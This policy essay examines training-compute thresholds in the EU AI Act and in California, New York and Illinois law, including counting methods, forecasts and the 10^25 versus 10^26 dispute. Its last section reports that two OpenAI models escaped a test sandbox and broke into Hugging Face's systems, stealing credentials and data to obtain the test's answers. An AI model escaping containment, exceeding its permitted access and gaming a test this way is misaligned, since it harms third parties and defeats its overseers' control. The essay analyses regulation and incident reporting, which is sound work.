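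Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class, but no list seems to be public yet, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have notified the Commission or how many rebuttals have succeeded.

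### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of a model or from the computers that trained it. The first method uses the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

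Erben and colleagues apply this to Llama 3 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. It trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

almost four times the threshold. They also estimate one round of fine-tuning. At 1,000 tokens per example, each example takes about 2.4 × 10^15 operations. With 16,000 examples in each of 9,000 steps, the total is 3.5 × 10^23, or about 1% of the main run.

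By this formula, a model trained on about 17 trillion tokens reaches the lower European threshold of 10^23 operations at one billion parameters and the higher threshold of 10^25 at a hundred billion.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Suppose 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, run for 70 days at 40% of that speed:

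16,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (6.05 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

The two methods often disagree. For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the formula gives 8 × 10^24 for a model and the chip records give 1.12 × 10^25, only the chip records put the model above the threshold. The researchers propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. In this example the mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, so the presumption would not apply.

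Reporting both figures would also help regulators catch mistakes, since chip records tend to include work that the formula leaves out. The study also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute and protecting employees who report undeclared training runs. These checks matter because the EU relies on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could already help, but they don't cover developers who own their computers. Chips with tamper-resistant operation counters would need years of development.

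### Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Regulators also have to decide which operations count toward the total. Recital 111 includes all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its guidelines. But researchers disagree about whether to count several common methods, and the choice can determine whether a model reaches the threshold.

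Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that only the main training run should count. They reasoned that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance describe that run alone, that later training adds little to the total, and that repeated measurement would be impractical because companies fine-tune the same model many times. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, would instead count all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, including computation used to produce training material tailored to that model. Regulators could let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

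Synthetic data is text that one AI model writes for training another. An essay by writers at Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI reports that generating such data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Recital 111 includes this compute in a model's total. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate standard datasets, since other developers could use the same data. If a model used 8.5 × 10^24 operations for training and another quarter of that for synthetic data, its total would be 1.06 × 10^25 under the recital but 8.5 × 10^24 under Erben and colleagues' proposal.

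In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. In a hypothetical larger case, a student with 30 billion parameters learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its teacher, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, also has to process each of the student's tokens.

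| What the regulator counts | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's outputs for the student | 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Also the teacher's own training | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 5.6 × 10^25 |

The student is well below the threshold if the regulator counts only the compute used to train it, which Epoch AI describes as typical of current policies. It is above the threshold if the regulator adds the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, as Erben and colleagues' rule would require. The compute used to train the teacher is harder to assign, because one teacher might have a dozen students and the full amount would be counted for each.

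The usual formula can leave out nearly all of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training rewards its successes. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10^13 operations working out each move and about 10^11 learning from it. A regulator who counted only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Both steps would count under the study's approach, because the practice games were tailored to the system's current level and would be much less useful for training another system.

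Training compute is harder to count for chatbots. Developers often ask another company's model to rate their own model's answers, then train on the ratings. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce the ratings, which others could reuse, but include the compute used to process the rated answers during training. Some developers also train separate reward models to judge answers. Epoch AI objects that current rules count none of this compute, although the reward model's quality largely determines what the main model learns.

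### Compute as a first filter

The debate about whether compute belongs in AI law began in earnest in 2024. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds would soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They conceded that direct tests of capability and estimates of risk are better measures of danger, but argued that an initial filter only has to find the models worth testing.

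Their case also relied on a compute threshold being hard to evade, since a developer who used less compute would get a weaker model. The evidence still supports this for the main training run. Erben and colleagues reproduce an analysis of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute predicted text better. Compute also helps predict average scores across many tests, though it is unreliable for any single test. However, researchers raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it with about 2% more compute.

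The claim that later training adds little compute has become less accurate. It was based on compute shares of around 1%, and the largest share Heim and Koessler knew of among large models was 14%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages, mainly to improve reasoning. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training and both trends continue, it overtakes pre-training in about five months. No developer could sustain that pace for long, because reasoning training would soon use up the whole budget.

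This later training also adds more capability per operation. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. This is a problem for the condition of *ordering*, because a small increase in compute can bring a large gain in capability, and a model with much more compute can still be worse.

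DeepSeek-R1 shows what this means for the European threshold. DeepSeek built it on a model with 671 billion parameters, of which only about 37 billion are active for any one token, and trained that model on about 14.8 trillion tokens. Since inactive parameters do no arithmetic, the formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Even with a fifth more compute added for reasoning training, R1's total is about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Yet in January 2025 it performed about as well as o1 on mathematics tests. R1 was one of the strongest reasoning models of its day, but its compute alone would not have put it in the class, though the Commission could have designated it.

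Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually as developers found more efficient methods. Regulators could respond to that by occasionally updating the threshold. Epoch AI raises the more serious objection that developers have changed which stages of training produce a model's abilities, and that nobody understands well how those stages interact. Moving the threshold cannot correct for this, since no single compute total separates models trained in different ways.

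Hooker was therefore right that the proxy would deteriorate quickly, but it is still useful as a filter. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear among the models with the largest compute budgets, and suggests using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. The European duties mostly fit that purpose, since they require developers to test and assess their models. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse than including a harmless one above it, because unless the model is designated, its developer has no duty under the Act to look for systemic risks.

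The *mechanism* condition is more clearly unmet, because nobody has identified a new cause of harm that appears at 10^25 operations, and the Act doesn't claim there is one.

### How many models qualify

The presumption is manageable only if officials can examine the models it covers. In 2024 the European Commission could expect few of them, because training a model with 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). To forecast how quickly the number would grow, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

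| End of year | Models above 10^25 (90% interval) | Median above 10^25 | Median above 10^26 | Share between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18–27 | 23 | 0 | 100% |
| 2025 | 32–64 | 45 | 7 | 84% |
| 2026 | 51–119 | 77 | 24 | 69% |
| 2027 | 76–201 | 117 | 47 | 60% |
| 2028 | 103–306 | 165 | 81 | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the two medians. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, the true counts always fell within its 90% intervals. This is weak support at 10^25, because the count there was zero until 2023 and then four. Their data cover only notable models, so the medians are probably somewhat low, but some of the models will never be on sale in Europe.

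Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24, and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for early 2027 range from about 10 models in the pessimistic scenario to about 80 in the optimistic one. Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built on are a single entry. A regulator who treated each released variant as a separate model would have many more to examine.

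These forecasts imply poor *separation*. By the median forecast, 53 models will be between 10^25 and 10^26 operations at the end of 2026. The two ways of counting compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about eight are within that factor above the lower threshold, and probably about as many are just below it. The choice of method could therefore decide the legal status of perhaps 15 models. Erben and colleagues consider such errors tolerable because thresholds work on the scale of tenfold differences, but that holds only for models far from the threshold.

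They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because the present one captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and reviewing it twice a year. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no timetable or formula. Under Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the change would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. By the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed the new threshold, so a tenfold increase would delay the growth in the count by only about two years. More efficient training, however, is a reason to lower the threshold.

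Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. A rival's larger run could change a developer's duties partway through training, so they also describe a version in which the regulator fixes the threshold for three months at a time.

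The Act's definition singles out the most advanced models at a given time, so a moving threshold would suit it better than the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations. For the same reason, neither the definition nor a moving threshold can define a hazard class.

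## The 10^26 line in American state laws

American states set their threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 training operations, ten times the European Union's. California, which passed the first of these laws, defines the class by this number alone, regardless of what a developer or official can show about how dangerous a particular model is. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the threshold, including some that had advanced the state of the art.

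### From an executive order to three state laws

President Biden introduced the figure in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (or far fewer, if it learned mainly from biological data). They had to report their training plans, their protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. The figure was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, which it never finished doing.

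No publicly known model had used that much compute in 2023. Outside estimates for GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, are around 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order targeted the next generation. It also covered computing clusters with a top speed of 10^20 operations a second, which could in theory perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The order identified no new danger that begins at 10^26, so the threshold, like the European one, does not meet the condition of *mechanism*.

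President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the number already appeared in other rules. Kumar and Manning note that Biden's last export regulations, the AI Diffusion Framework, used 10^26 to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration abandoned that framework within months. In California, a 2024 bill called SB 1047 applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that the bill had no way to add other metrics as the technology changed, and that it might cover routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a comparison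 by CCIA, a technology industry association.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 ...". A foundation model learned from a broad dataset and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The total includes computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

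Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more to do:

| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
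| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators had narrowed the bill by raising the revenue threshold and dropping a plan for independent audits starting in 2030. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

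Revenue determines how heavy a developer's duties are, but most of the duties apply only to models above the compute line. If a large company has one model at 2 × 10^26 operations and five at 8 × 10^25, its safety framework needs to cover only the first. Under the law, a company is a frontier developer only if it uses enough compute itself to cross the line, so a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is normally not covered.

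New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, however few operations the smaller model used. The distillation provision would have dealt with part of the problem that the European rules leave open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's. The amended act keeps the 10^26 line, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

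Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it adds reporting requirements for large developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It uses the same compute threshold as the other two laws but has stricter oversight. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that independent auditors must review developers' safety practices every year, much as California's legislators had once planned.

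The three laws share a purpose as well as the 10^26 threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's law aims to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, and credits it with inspiring the other two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus among the states on making developers publish safety frameworks and carry them out. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But each law still depends on a prescriptive rule, the 10^26 threshold, to determine which models it covers.

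California's legislators expected the line to need review. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, which only the legislature can change.

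### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and SB 53 doesn't require them to reveal it. According to the California Legislature's summary, the law also exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests. Until December 2026, outsiders therefore had to guess which models were above the line.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. He wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), an article mainly about using pretraining loss to pace AI development.

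Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar statement the same day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, he said some of the models had used considerably less than 10^26. He acknowledged that publishing this hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the matter too important to keep secret. He also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the internet forum LessWrong.

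A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, even if it is the best in the world at writing software. The statute doesn't require Anthropic to publish a safety report on that model, though Anthropic may still do so, as it does for its major releases.

Anthropic did not disclose totals for individual models or name those below the line. The word "most" allows for exceptions, which could include its strongest models. No one outside the company has confirmed the figures. A regulator would also need to know whether the figures include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the operations of a larger model used to train a smaller one.

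Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, replied to backslashN with estimates of the missing information. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably under 10^26 and the larger Mythos and Fable models were probably over it. His essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* had put one model, probably Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27, and the disclosure doesn't rule this out.

For Opus 4, though, Nesov had to revise his estimate. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, and now guesses about 450 billion and 60. With the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the two sets of assumptions give:

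- 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26
- 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The first total is three times the legal threshold and the second is below it, although both are for the same model. Nesov inferred the parameter count partly from Anthropic's prices, which are very indirect evidence of whether a statute applies.

He also points out that it is unclear what kind of operation Anthropic counted. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or shorter, less precise 8-bit ones, and they usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the ratio is about 4.4. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 both refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision. At the usual ratio, chips that could complete a run of 6 × 10^25 16-bit operations could perform 1.2 × 10^26 8-bit operations in the same time. The 8-bit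 run would be above the line but would not necessarily produce a better model.

Training compute had seemed strongest on *measurability*, but these problems weaken its claim to meet even that condition.

The disclosure is also further evidence against *ordering*. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, though that estimate could also be too high. If it is roughly right, some of Anthropic's 2026 models surpassed Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute, yet only Grok 4 would be a frontier model in California.

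### Why the critical value drifts

A sparse model, such as DeepSeek's R1, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can reach the same ability with fewer training operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time performs like an ordinary one trained with three times the compute, and that one that uses a thirtieth performs like an ordinary one trained with six times the compute. With the sixfold advantage, a result that took 10^26 operations with an ordinary design would take about 1.7 × 10^25. Better data and better reinforcement learning reduce the total further.

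Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that such improvements amount to about a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. If a given ability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

With g = 6, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today needs 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After three years it needs 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The time it takes to fall tenfold, to 10^25, is

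t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

Other estimates are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain a year, and halving every 14 months is a 1.8-fold gain. The think tank CNAS estimates that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, so the number of operations needed would fall more slowly.

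| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. The index measures ability rather than efficiency, and developers were also using more compute, but the acceleration coincided with the shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate again as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

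Little public evidence is available to check him. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied the question inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

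Another assumption is that the compute needed for every ability falls at the same rate. The sixfold figure is an average over general benchmarks, and the rate for designing a pathogen or breaking into a network could be quite different. The formula also assumes that every developer can use a discovery immediately. A leading company may keep a method secret for a year or more, in which case the compute that a smaller developer needs falls later.

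Even under the slower estimates, regulators would have had to move the 10^26 line well below the European figure to keep covering models as capable as those Biden's order was written for. About 3.1 years separate the order from Anthropic's disclosure. At a sixfold yearly gain, what took 10^26 operations with the methods of October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 by December 2026. At a 2.8-fold gain, it would take about 4 × 10^24.

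Ionization energies, by contrast, are constants. If hydrogen's ionization energy of 13.6 eV fell sixfold each year, it would be about 2.3 eV after one year, and green light could ionize hydrogen. A radiation inspector would have to reclassify lamps, and eventually household bulbs, as ionizing sources, though the bulbs had not changed. The compute line similarly fails the condition of *stability*, because the same number of operations that produced a harmless model in 2023 could produce a dangerous one in 2026.

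The growing number of large models, however, is a reason to raise the threshold, as it is in Europe. Epoch AI concludes from its forecasts that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to cover the few most advanced models of the day, but if the purpose is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold must fall as efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach that level.

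### The dispute over 10^25

According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers since June 2026, and had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. He argued that the lower figure was needed because 10^26 alone would miss some highly capable models and had already left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. Also in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond.

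By October a federal bill with the 10^25 line was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked it on X, opening his post by asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He attributed the draft to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but he objected that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

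Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation. He said the leading models used about 10^27 operations, so the proposed line of 10^25 was a hundred times too low to single them out. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also argued the rule might protect rich laboratories from competition, because they could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

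Four days later Anthropic published its figures, which weaken the first of these arguments. If some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, they were less than ten times above a line at 10^25. Sacks could still be right about the very largest models, but a law with a line near 10^27 would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026, including some he would presumably call frontier models.

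McCandlish answers the charge of self-interest by saying that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. He can't see other developers' training records, but he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models fall between the two lines. He thinks it's reasonable for the law to cover them. This is a fair reply about which models would be covered, but it doesn't address Sacks's point about fixed costs, since a company of Anthropic's size can pay for an extra safety report far more easily than a firm with forty employees.

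A 10^25 line would cover training runs that a well-funded startup can afford, so Sacks's concern is realistic if the law has no other test. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26, which very few startups can afford. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, the lower line would also roughly triple the number of models covered.

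Most of the startups that Sacks wants to protect, however, adapt existing models rather than train large ones from scratch, and California's wording excludes them unless they use enough compute themselves. McCandlish's version is also limited to large developers. If Congress copied California's revenue test, a company with $50 million in sales could cross 10^25 and still avoid the most expensive duties. But the test would also exempt a laboratory that has billions in investment but almost no revenue because it has no product yet.

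A line at 10^25 seems easy to defend if crossing it triggers only a transparency report. Annual audits like those Illinois requires would be a serious expense for a young company, so a law that combined them with the 10^25 line would also need a company-size test.

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as the next step after SB 53. Two bills based on the recommendations followed on 7 December. One of them, AB 1, would lower the SB 53 line to 10^25, place evaluators inside AI companies and strengthen enforcement, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

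Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports AB 1 and rejects the idea that it would help large laboratories at the expense of their competitors. He thinks its meaningful restrictions fall only on the large ones and would put them at a disadvantage. This is a stronger reply to Sacks than McCandlish's if the final text spares smaller firms.

Either side's threshold would soon be outdated. A law passed in California in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about 13 months after the bill's introduction. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost sevenfold in that time, offsetting most of the tenfold reduction in the threshold before it took effect.

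## The Hugging Face breach and the laws that might have covered it

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has cited the case as one that California's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations does not cover. He may be right, but neither model's training compute seems to be public. In both Europe and California, other parts of the law matter at least as much as the compute threshold.

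### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, which take many steps on their own towards a goal. On 8 July some of them reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI describes these actions as unintended.

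Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its own test was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but the company didn't yet know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own test only after an internal alert on 19 July. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

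Constantin (2026) describes earlier signs in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*: an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Constantin reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) says they used four accounts on four other companies' services. The breach is not known to have injured anyone, and there seems to be no public estimate of its cost.

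One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, though the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than customers get. The other was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage, and OpenAI has since deactivated it.

OpenAI describes the prototype as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. If "scale" refers to training compute, a regulator measuring compute would rate the two models about the same, although the prototype was far more involved in the attack. The kind of training and the missing safeguards may explain more of the danger than the amount of compute does. This comparison is only suggestive, because the prototype may also have run more of the tests.

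### Release status under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty already applied in July. GPT-5.6 Sol is very probably such a model, because outside estimates put GPT-4 well above the compute threshold in 2023, and OpenAI is unlikely to have used much less compute for a leading model three years later.

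Constantin warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype, which did most of the work. The likely reason is the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A prototype that never goes on the market could therefore stay outside the Act whether its developer used 10^24 operations or 10^28, and lowering the compute threshold would not change this.

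OpenAI might still have trouble relying on that exception. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same run, the prototype could count as a version of a model already on the market. If OpenAI trained it separately, its claim to the exception looks much stronger, but the phrase "comparable in scale" is consistent with either possibility.

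Even for a model in the class, the event has to be a "serious incident". The definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes has four branches:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The first doesn't fit the breach. The second probably doesn't either, because Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines. The third could apply if the private data included personal information about Europeans, and the fourth could apply if copying someone's code and credentials counts as serious harm to property. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. Its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity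 breaches, among other events, and to send a first report within five days.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office. It risked little by doing so, since the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

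OpenAI's duty to report the breach may have depended on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, though this is an inference from the text of the Act. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, OpenAI had to report the model's part in the attack. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell the AI Office, even though Hugging Face could have suffered nearly the same harm. Companies usually test their most capable models before releasing them, so the next such incident could easily involve only an unreleased model.

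### Training compute and the definition of an incident in California

California's SB 53 handles unreleased models better. According to National Law Review, a developer comes under the law as soon as it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. An internal prototype can therefore be a frontier model even if its developer never releases it.

Whether SB 53 covered these two models therefore depends on their training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI could be a frontier developer because of another model, but it has to report only incidents that involve a frontier model. The available hints conflict, since Sacks's figure for leading models is well above the threshold and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it.

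The two models could also have been on opposite sides of the threshold. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the prototype with 8 × 10^25, the totals would be "comparable", but the law would cover only Sol, even though the prototype did most of the damage. If the figures were reversed, the law would cover only the prototype.

McCandlish, whose statement IT之家 reported, has no access to OpenAI's training data, so he can't have checked the figure himself. He appears to have been citing a California review, probably the one behind the recommendations the state published on 18 November. If state officials have seen OpenAI's records, his claim is much stronger. The governor's summary of the recommendations mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments, but gives no compute figure for any of them.

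SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, and the breach might not have met that definition at any level of compute. The law lists four kinds. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (its parameters) and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. MultiState (2025) gives the minimum for such a risk as injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage, and nothing known about the breach comes close to either.

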